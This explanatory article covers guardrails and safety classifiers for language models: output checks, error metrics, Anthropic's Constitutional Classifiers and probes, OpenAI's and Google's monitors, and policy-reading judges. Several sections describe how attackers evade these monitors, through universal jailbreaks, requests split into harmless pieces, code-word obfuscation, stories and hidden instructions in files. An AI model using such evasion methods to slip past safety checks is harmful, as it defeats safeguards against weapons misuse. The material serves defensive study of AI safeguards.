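# Guardrails for language model outputs, and whether AI can reliably judge AI in real time

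## How an output check works and how its mistakes are counted

A guardrail is a check on what a language model receives, writes or tries to do, plus the action taken when something fails the check. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, changes the model itself. A guardrail sits outside the model, so the company running a product can tighten or loosen it without changing the model. In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) introduced an open-source toolkit for building such checks and advised developers to use it alongside safety training rather than on its own.

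A guardrail needs a policy, meaning written rules on what the model may and may not produce, and something to apply it. Usually this is an AI judge, either a trained classifier or a prompted language model, that decides whether an output or action breaks the rules. Machines do the checking because human moderators could not read a popular chatbot's traffic in real time. It is hard to say whether machines do this well enough without knowing what passes through a check and what its makers count as a mistake.

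### One request, from gateway to log

Suppose an insurance company employee asks an AI assistant to read a claim file and email the claimant a summary. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model inside a program that carries out the actions the model proposes. Engineers call that program the "harness" and the actions "tool calls."

The request may first reach a gateway, a server between the company's applications and the models and tools they use. Many applications can share one gateway, which makes it a convenient place for a check. The gateway from the data company Databricks can replace personal details with placeholders before the model gets the text, or block the request. LiteLLM's *Microsoft Purview Guardrail*, the manual for a similar product, lists checks before and after the model call, as well as a logging mode that sends the prompt and response to Microsoft's compliance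 service for audit without blocking anything.

A gateway covers only the actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, and by its analysis a plain gateway reliably covers only one, tool calls over HTTP. An agent bypasses the gateway when it opens its own network connection or starts a tool as a local process.

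The input check comes next. It covers the employee's message and, in a careful deployment, everything else the model is about to read. Anthropic runs such checks on its Claude models, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns users that a file, a search result or a stored memory can trigger a block even if the user never typed the offending words. The claim file in the example is worth checking because a dishonest claimant could have hidden an instruction in it to approve the payment. Microsoft scans for such hidden instructions both in the user's input and in whatever a tool sends back. However, an input check cannot assess the answer, which does not exist yet, and a worrying question often gets a harmless reply.

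The model now reads the file and proposes to send an e-mail. A tool-call check examines the proposed action and its arguments, including who the recipient is, what the message contains and whether this employee may send it. Judging the wording alone is not enough. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes everything on a disk. It argues that Llama Guard, a widely used judge of text, will judge that command by the surrounding words and not by the fact that nobody can undo the deletion. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) likewise holds that agents need checks on tool arguments, the state of the system and later effects.

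*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tested a design in which the check can pass a tool call or return corrective feedback so that the agent tries again. After two failed retries, the system permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history of the interaction.

The output check comes last and reads the answer meant for the employee. Some judges read the answer alone. An exchange classifier reads it together with the conversation that led to it, which helps when an innocent-looking reply completes a harmful request. Output checks cost more time and computing than input checks, as the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) points out, since they have to wait for the model and then process more text. (OpenAI's moderation scores, for one, arrive only after the full answer is ready.)

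If an answer fails the check, the system can block it, redact the offending part, have the model rewrite it, or send it to a human reviewer. It can also fall back, which means handing the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic chooses between these options by type of danger. Risky biology requests to Claude Opus 5.5 fall back to the older Opus 5, and risky cybersecurity requests fall back to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user in each case. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's private reasoning without falling back to another model. OpenAI leaves the choice to the developer. Its moderation service returns scores, which the company advises treating as signals and not as automatic blocking decisions.

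A log should record each step: the check's input, its decision, and what happened next. If the entries are complete enough for someone else to review the decision later, they form an audit trail.

A platform can offer a check at every point and still leave some of them off. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, an agent's guardrail completely overrides the underlying model's guardrail. In Microsoft's example, the builder sets violence detection for the user's input and the final output but not for tool calls, so Foundry doesn't scan the tool calls for violence.

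### What does the checking

Pattern rules are the simplest kind of checker. A rule compares text or tool arguments with a fixed description, such as the format of a card number or a list of forbidden commands. It always gives the same verdict on the same input, but it catches only the cases its author thought of.

Small text classifiers learn from labelled examples and return a score for each category of harm. Many adapt BERT, a compact language model from 2018, and *SAFESHIELD* (2026) describes such guardrails as needing little computing power. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judges that they capture meaning less well than modern language models do.

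A guard model is a full language model fine-tuned to act as a judge. Llama Guard, from Meta, is the best-known family. The prompt contains the conversation and a description of each category of forbidden content. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories. The probability of the first word, "safe" or "unsafe", serves as a score.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model being checked rather than its text. The model computes these numbers anyway as it writes, so a probe adds little computation, but only someone with access to the model's internals can build one.

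Prompted language models need no special training. The operator writes an instruction asking whether a response breaks the policy, and a general-purpose model answers. Operators can change the rules by editing the instruction, but each verdict requires another model call. They can also combine checkers in a cascade, where a check that uses little compute runs on all traffic and sends only suspicious cases to one that uses more.

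Most of these methods reached the market within a short time. On 10 August 2022 OpenAI opened its free Moderation endpoint, which Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *New and improved content moderation tooling*, described as a set of GPT-based classifiers for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. Their technical paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, explained how they labelled the data and found rare violations to train on. The chip company NVIDIA released NeMo Guardrails in 2023. It used a prompted language model to check both the user's messages and the model's replies. With GPT-3.5 as the checker, it blocked close to 99% of harmful prompts, compared with 93% without the checks, but it also blocked 2% of helpful ones. In December 2023 Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, complained that existing moderation tools could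 not distinguish a user's words from a model's, enforced one fixed policy each, and ran on small models that customers could not retrain. Their guard model took the policy as part of its input. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* has since announced a successor built on GPT-4o that also reads images, and NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* now lists checks on retrieved documents and tool calls. Llama Guard has reached version 4 and competes with guard models such as WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, while Anthropic has built its own Constitutional Classifiers for a few severe dangers.

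### Counting the mistakes

A check can have four outcomes, two correct and two wrong. Here are invented counts of each for 1,000 responses that people have labelled by hand. "Positive" means the check flagged the response.

| | Check flags it | Check passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the policy | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Acceptable | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
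| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures are fractions of these numbers:

- The base rate is the share of responses that really violate the policy: 100/1,000, or 10%.
- The flag rate is the share that the check flags, rightly or wrongly: 125/1,000, or 12.5%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that the check wrongly flags: 45/900, or 5%.
- The false-negative rate is the share of violations that the check misses: 20/100, or 20%. Recall is the rest, 80%.
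- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 80/125, or 64%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 71%.

The 45 false alarms are only 5% of acceptable responses, but they make up 36% of all flags, and that share rises as violations become rarer. F1 weighs misses and false alarms equally, which suits almost nobody who has to choose between them.

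Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the figure most likely to mislead. It is 93.5% in the table, but a check that never flagged anything would score 90%. The problem is not confined to invented numbers. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, ran seven guard models on about 35,000 answers to risky Chinese queries, all of them disguised in some way. WildGuard reached an accuracy of 82% and caught 23% of the unsafe answers. (The reference labels came largely from other language models, with experts auditing samples, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

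Most judges produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the check flags an item. A lower threshold catches more violations but also wrongly flags more acceptable material. Yang and colleagues evaluated Qwen3Guard, which can return a middle verdict between safe and unsafe. When they counted the middle verdict as safe, the model's recall was 45% and its false-positive rate 7%; when they counted it as unsafe, the figures rose to 60% and 15%. Both pairs are valid measurements of the same model. OpenAI warns that customers may have to recalibrate their thresholds when it upgrades its moderation model. It is also easy to confuse which settings are stricter. Microsoft's table of severity settings labels "Low" the least restrictive, but Microsoft also says this setting flags everything from low severity upwards, which should make it the strictest.

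Even a better judge cannot always avoid the trade-off between blocking allowed outputs and missing forbidden ones. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a limit for models that can write any text of finite length. A guard that runs as a computer program can block every forbidden output and let every allowed one through only if an algorithm can determine, for each possible output, whether it breaks the policy. Only some policies meet that condition. The proof does not show how often errors happen in practice.

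A false-positive rate also depends on which acceptable items went into the test. Yang and colleagues measured theirs on safe answers to risky queries, and they caution that it does not show how often a judge would interfere with ordinary requests. The rate also depends on the policy. Anthropic's biology classifiers block "dual-use" requests, which could be used for medicine or for a weapon, so flagging an honest virologist's dual-use request counts as correct.

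Live traffic adds a further difficulty, because nobody has labelled it. The operator knows that the check flagged 125 responses in 1,000 and does not know how the 125 divide. The flag rate mixes three quantities:

flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

With the numbers from the table, the flag rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125, or 12.5%. A perfect check on traffic with 12.5% violations would have the same flag rate, and so would a check with a 12.5% false-positive rate on traffic with no violations. As long as a check flags violations more often than it flags acceptable items, its false-positive rate can't be higher than its flag rate. To estimate the false-positive rate more precisely, people have to label a sample of what the check flagged and a sample of what it passed.

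Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85%. That is a drop in the flag rate, which could fall because the classifier raises fewer false alarms or because it misses more real violations. Most of the eliminated fallbacks were probably false positives, since Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and checked that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use content. Flag rates also change with the traffic, so a fallback rate on a benchmark reflects the prompts as much as the classifier. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that Fable 5's fallback rate was 100% on one independent benchmark, ProgramBench, and varied across the others.

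People who accept these definitions still disagree about what should make the decision. Some favour a classifier trained on a single narrow danger, as Anthropic does for biology, because a small model with one job can learn a difficult boundary in detail and run on every request. Others favour a model that reads the written policy each time it judges, so that the rules can be changed by editing a document, without new training. A third group wants fixed rules enforced outside any model wherever possible. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, checking each tool call against a policy in the formal language Lean before the call runs.

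## The case for classifiers trained on a narrow danger

Almost no chatbot requests involve nerve agents or pandemic viruses, so a classifier that looks only for help with such weapons can easily classify nearly all traffic. Anthropic is the main proponent of this approach. Its Constitutional Classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

The case also depends on what an attacker needs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reason that a single leaked answer would not enable an amateur to build a weapon, because the amateur would need detailed, correct answers to most of a long series of questions and could not tell right answers from wrong ones. They therefore design their classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. A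 classifier that lets an occasional answer through can still keep the attacker from getting enough answers to build the weapon.

They illustrate this with a simplified process in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which favours the defender because a trick that works on one question will often work on the next. A trick that works on nearly all of them is called a universal jailbreak.

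OpenAI worked with outside biosecurity experts to map how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and concluded that the person would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months. That also gives the company a chance to notice the pattern and ban the account.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

A classifier needs many labelled examples, and real conversations about making chemical weapons are too rare to supply them. Sharma and colleagues instead had a language model write the examples, starting from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules about what is permitted and forbidden. In the chemical version, forbidden topics included acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production, while permitted topics included listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry.

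A model that had not been trained to refuse requests then wrote questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translated and paraphrased this material and inserted it into known jailbreaks, so that the classifier would be trained on the same content in many forms. They used a language model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They also added a large amount of harmless text, because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry is likely to treat all chemistry as dangerous.

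This produced two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer and, after every token (a word or part of a word), updates a score that estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the system, whose results are easy to confuse. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that extracted answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 took an active part. A language model graded each answer against a rubric built from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. After an estimated 4,700 hours, none of the 113 submitted reports had succeeded on all ten questions. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's,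 the best participant managed six. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any commercial product.

The later, practical version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and covered only chemical weapons. The researchers tested it with 5,681 machine-written jailbreak attempts, using techniques they had kept out of the training data. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

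The paid attackers therefore tested a version too strict to sell, and the version that could be sold was tested only with automated attacks. Broader coverage also brought more false positives. When the researchers applied the improved method to the full set of CBRN weapons, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. That figure is not quite comparable with the 0.38% one, which is an increase over an unguarded model, but the gap supports the view that a classifier should have as narrow a job as possible.

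The same experiment gives direct evidence for training a judge rather than only prompting one. Sharma and colleagues tested the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge in three setups: with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 worked examples. The small trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than any of the three, refused less of the ordinary traffic and cost less to run. The result is strong, but it covers one danger and one generation of models, and it does not show how a current model would do with a well-written policy.

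It is unclear how well the first generation held up. The 2025 paper reports no universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. One report looked like a success only because a bug let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic now acknowledges that one universal jailbreak was found in a bug bounty on the first generation, but does not specify which programme.

### Reading the question and the answer together

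*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic's researchers found by continuing to attack their own system. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and has the model put them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance by substituting innocent words for sensitive ones. Both attacks exploit the separation between the two classifiers, since the input classifier receives the request only in fragments and the output classifier receives text that seems to be about something else.

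These tricks make the model worse at its job, so an attacker who has to use a disguise gets poorer help. Claude Opus 4 normally scores 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but it scored 32% under one such attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that weakens the model even less.

To fix this, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first assesses the prompt alone, then reassesses the whole exchange every few tokens as the model writes. With the prompt as context, it can assess a paragraph of innocent words differently if the prompt told the model to use those words as a code. This required no special training method, because they ran their existing input classifier on the full exchange.

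The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair because a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced the small output classifier and processed every answer as it was generated.

### Using the expensive classifier less

To reduce computing costs, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a screening classifier about a third the size of the main one passes on roughly 10% of traffic. The main classifier was by then a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The screening threshold can be low because a false alarm at that stage uses some computing time but does not disrupt the user.

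The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The updated main classifier by itself used three times less than its predecessor, which leaves a factof about 1.8 for the two-stage design.

A cascade can't stop an answer that its screening classifier passes, however good the main classifier is. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the screening threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks in their internal collection. Because the screening ran on everything, it then accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute. To save much more, they needed a screening check that used almost no compute.

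### Reading the model's activations

Activation probes come close to that, since they reuse numbers that the model has already computed. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If ψ_t stands for the activations at token t, W for the weights and b for a constant, then

z_t = W·ψ_t + b

p_t = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Here p_t is the probe's estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful, based on everything up to token t. The raw score z_t is a logit, so zero corresponds to a probability of 50% and higher values correspond to higher probabilities. Anthropic's probe combines the activations from every layer of the model, which worked better than using only some layers.

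Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

A probe this simple makes two kinds of mistake that its developers had to train away. One is the isolated spike, where a single harmless word happens to produce a high score and the system cuts off a good answer. The remedy is logit smoothing, which replaces each logit with the average of the last M logits:

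z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

Windows of about 16 tokens worked best. Much shorter windows failed to smooth out spikes, and much longer ones made real danger harder to detect. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

The other kind of mistake comes from the labels. Each training exchange is labelled harmful or harmless as a whole, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two answers open with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the paragraph's score up because of one answer and down because of the other, so the probe would end up giving harmless text a score near 50%.

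Cunningham and colleagues avoid this with a softmax-weighted loss. The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and here each token's share of the penalty depends on how dangerous the probe already rates it:

L = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z̄_s/τ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the researchers set it to 1. At that setting, a token with a smoothed logit of 3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one with a logit of −4.

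In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore rate the safety paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty, provided it is confident once the danger appears. In a harmless exchange, the weight falls on whichever tokens the probe rated most dangerous, so one confident false alarm brings a large penalty. That matches how the system works, since a single flag ends the answer. The probe let through the most attacks with neither smoothing nor weighting, and the fewest with both.

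They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work hadn't been used to train any classifier. To make the comparison fair, they set every classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The best probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It beat the small screening classifier and almost matched the one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions, so it would be a poor replacement for the main classifier.

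The most useful finding was that probes and text classifiers make different errors. Two text classifiers tended to agree on which attacks were harder. The probe and the main text classifier agreed less, even though both had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the main classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone, and more than averaging the two text classifiers. The researchers chose the weights for the average using the same attacks they measured the result on, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is. But equal weights worked nearly as well, so the choice probably made little difference.

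The final system puts these pieces together. The probe reads every exchange as the model writes. If its score crosses a threshold, the classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

In an invented example, if the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the exchange passes, although the probe alone would have stopped it. On traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The system therefore cleared more than 99% of the exchanges that the probe sent to the classifier.

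### How hard the systems were to break

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four systems: the old pair of classifiers, the exchange classifier, the cascade of two text classifiers, and the final version with the probe. Attackers received eight CBRN questions and tried to find one strategy that would extract detailed answers to all of them. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. As in 2025, an answer counted if it earned at least half the rubric score of an unguarded model. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

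Some systems received far more attention than others, so the researchers divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries. They left out users whom the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, since some people had probably joined for the free access.

| System | Computing cost, old pair = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals on live traffic |
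|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and hard to dispute. If the old pair added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, 3.5% of that is a little under 1%, which agrees with Anthropic's estimate of the final system's overhead.

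The robustness figures are much shakier, because they rest on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 vulnerabilities. The widest gap in the table is between the old pair, with 13, and the final system, with 1. The final system received 22% of their combined queries, so if both were equally hard to break, it would have at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time by chance. The corresponding figure for the old pair and the exchange classifier is about 25%. Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce a result that favourable a little under 5% of the time. So there is fair evidence that the newer designs as a group are harder to break, but very little about which of them is hardest. Even these calculations treat each vulnerability as an independent event, although a few skilled people may have found most of them.

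The test conditions also changed between campaigns. Before testing the cascade, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers the old questions and rubrics to practise on, and raised the reward for attacks that worked on every question. These changes probably helped the attackers, in which case the newer systems did better than the table suggests. The guarded model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5.

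A more serious worry is that failure to find a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme is weak evidence about what a determined expert could do. No participant in the programme found a jailbreak that made the cascade answer every question as fully as an unguarded model would. Expert attackers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools, as Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote. They report no such break of the final system, in which an estimated 1,736 hours of paid attack found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. But the cascade's bounty had not produced a full universal jailbreak either. The classifiers make an attack slower and more expensive, which is a defensible aim against amateurs but helps less against a well-funded group.

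The 0.05% refusal figure comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the classifiers ran on live traffic but their verdicts did not affect users. It measures the share of all exchanges that were flagged, whether harmful or not. Anthropic's summary calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the researchers do not report having people label the flagged exchanges. This error does not weaken the case much, because a flag rate of 0.05% means that the system would wrongly stop at most about one ordinary exchange in 2,000.

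Anthropic also describes the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% improvement. In the researchers' own comparison, the old pair refused 0.073% of live traffic, so the improvement was about a third. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused less than the final system. Adding the probe greatly reduced the computation the safeguard needed and may have made it harder to break, but it slightly increased refusals.

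All of this evidence comes from the company that sells the guarded models. Cunningham and colleagues published their work at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, but reviewers could not rerun the attacks.

### Similar designs at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each built a check that uses little compute, backed by one that uses more, so Anthropic's claims are not the only evidence for the general design. The two companies differ on what the low-compute check should look for.

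OpenAI first used its biology monitor with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and kept the same models for GPT-5. The first tier checks only whether the content relates to biology. If it does, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) assigns the response to a category in OpenAI's list of biological threats. The list separates weaponization from high-risk and low-risk dual-use biology. General scientific explanation is low-risk, while detailed help with modifying or stabilizing a virus is high-risk even when the purpose is a vaccine. The monitor scans user messages, calls to external tools and the final answer.

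Topic is an easier question than danger, and a disguise that hides harmful intent may still leave the subject recognizable. The drawback is that every biology student's homework goes to the expensive model. OpenAI reports these results:

| Tier | What it has to pick out | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Conversations about biology | 96% | 74% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization or high-risk dual-use content | 84% | 65% |

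The monitor's figures are worse than Anthropic's, but the tests have little in common. OpenAI built the monitor's test from borderline cases and from jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so ordinary traffic should be easier. Still, the monitor missed about one in six violations on that set, and about one in three of its flags was wrong. OpenAI says it prioritized recall over precision. The topic classifier's misses are more serious than their number alone indicates, because a conversation it fails to recognize as biology never reaches the monitor.

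Human attackers had little success against the full system. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology, who spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks of GPT-5. Only three contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for a weapon, and it judged that the monitor would have blocked all three. FAR.AI, an outside research group, spent 80 hours on the system and found a possible way past every layer, though the quality of the answers dropped substantially. Anthropic's tests had shown the same trade-off between disguise and usefulness.

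OpenAI's results are clearer evidence for a narrow scope than for a specially trained classifier. The second tier of OpenAI's system is a reasoning model that sorts answers into written categories, much like a judge that reads a policy.

Google DeepMind's work is closer to Anthropic's final system, and the researchers are franker about where it fails. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is a harder domain than nerve agents because a person defending a network asks many of the same questions as a person attacking one, and both resemble ordinary programming. The probes read only what users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results do not show how well a probe would judge the model's answers.

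The researchers trained their probes on short prompts because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table compares a simple probe, which averages its score over the whole prompt, with their preferred probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a judge.

| Test | Simple probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
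|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short questions about security wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
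| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by another AI to hide them missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts because a few dangerous lines barely change an average taken over a million tokens. The preferred probe instead averages scores within ten-token windows and uses the highest average, which fixed the problem without any long training examples. Some other designs that picked out the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but wrongly flagged large shares of harmless long prompts, 82% in one case.

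The table also supports Anthropic's finding that probes and language models make different errors. The preferred probe was better at known jailbreaks and very long prompts, and Gemini was better at attacks spread over several turns. Kramár and colleagues combined them by using the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sending the cases in between to Gemini. A very high score therefore blocks a request outright, whereas Anthropic's probe can only pass an exchange or refer it. Gemini handled about 8% of the cases, and the combination made fewer weighted errors than Gemini alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

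The last row of the table weakens the wider claim most. The preferred probe missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Anthropic argues that a probe is harder to fool than a text classifier because an attacker cannot easily manipulate a model's internal activations. Google's test suggests that rewording an attack can be enough to fool a probe, at least one that sees only the prompt. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has nonetheless put probes informed by this research into live versions of Gemini.

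Their figures also show that a narrow classifier raises more false alarms on harmless questions about its own subject. The preferred probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests but 6.7% of harmless questions about security. Sharma and colleagues also saw refusals rise more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. A company can truthfully report a tiny refusal rate while the chemists and security engineers among its customers have harmless questions refused every week. In an extreme case, Claude Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology queries blocked.

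A narrow classifier is also slow to change. Sharma and colleagues argue that the constitution makes the system flexible, since anyone can edit a list of rules in English. But the classifier is trained on examples generated from that list, so after an edit the developers have to generate new examples, retrain, reset the thresholds and find people to attack the result. A probe must also be retrained for each new model, because it depends on that model's activations. A large AI company can do this work for a handful of weapons that change little from year to year. A bank or a school with forty rules, several of them revised last month, could not do the same for each rule.

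## The case for a judge that reads the written policy

A bank or school with forty changing rules usually has them in a document, because its staff have to follow them too. Supporters of policy-reading judges want to put that document into the judge's input. One judge can then serve several products, each with its own policy.

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) gives examples of such rules. A recruitment chatbot must not discriminate in hiring, a financial adviser must give the disclaimers regulators require, and a learning platform must keep out material unsuitable for children. Rules also change. OpenAI often launches a model under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the real risks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that a policy-reading judge lets the company make these adjustments faster than it could retrain a classifier.

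Supporters also expect better explanations. A developer cannot tell from a classifier's score of 0.83 why it flagged a response. If a judge works through the policy and cites a clause, the developer can check that clause and will sometimes find that the rule is badly written.

Suppose a shop's chatbot works under this refund policy:

1. Customers can return unused items within 30 days of delivery for a full refund.
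2. The shop refunds clearance items only as store credit.
3. Refunds over £200 need a manager's approval.

A customer asks for a refund on an unused £40 lamp that she bought in the clearance sale and received 12 days ago. The chatbot replies that she is within the 30-day limit and will get £40 back on her card. This reply complies with clauses 1 and 3 but breaks clause 2. A classifier trained on weapons or hate speech would pass it, because it is wrong only under this shop's policy.

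### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two guard models (120b and 20b) that anyone can download. OpenAI made them by further training its open reasoning models, gpt-oss. The guard models are based on Safety Reasoner, an internal judge that OpenAI trained by rewarding consistent verdicts on whether material broke a given policy.

The operator supplies a policy and the text to check, and the model writes out its reasoning followed by a label. One setup, from Mozilla.ai's manual page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, puts the policy in the system message, which holds the model's standing instructions, and adds a line telling the model to end with VIOLATION or SAFE. For the lamp, the model should note that the customer bought a clearance item and that clause 2 allows only store credit, then end with VIOLATION. The operator can also choose low, medium or high reasoning effort.

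OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In the hardest, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The other two tests used OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset and ToxicChat, a public set of user messages to a chatbot.

| Model | Every policy right | F1, 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat |
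|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A score of 46% could reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. If mistakes on different policies were independent, it could mean 86% accuracy on each of five policies or 95% on each of fifteen, but OpenAI does not say how many policies there were. The comparison with the original gpt-oss models is more informative. The extra training raised the larger model's score by about 14 percentage points, which suggests that a model can learn to apply several policies at once. A small model with this training did about as well as GPT-5.

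All three tests used OpenAI's own policies or a prompt adapted from them, so the results do not show how well the models would apply rules written by a shopkeeper.

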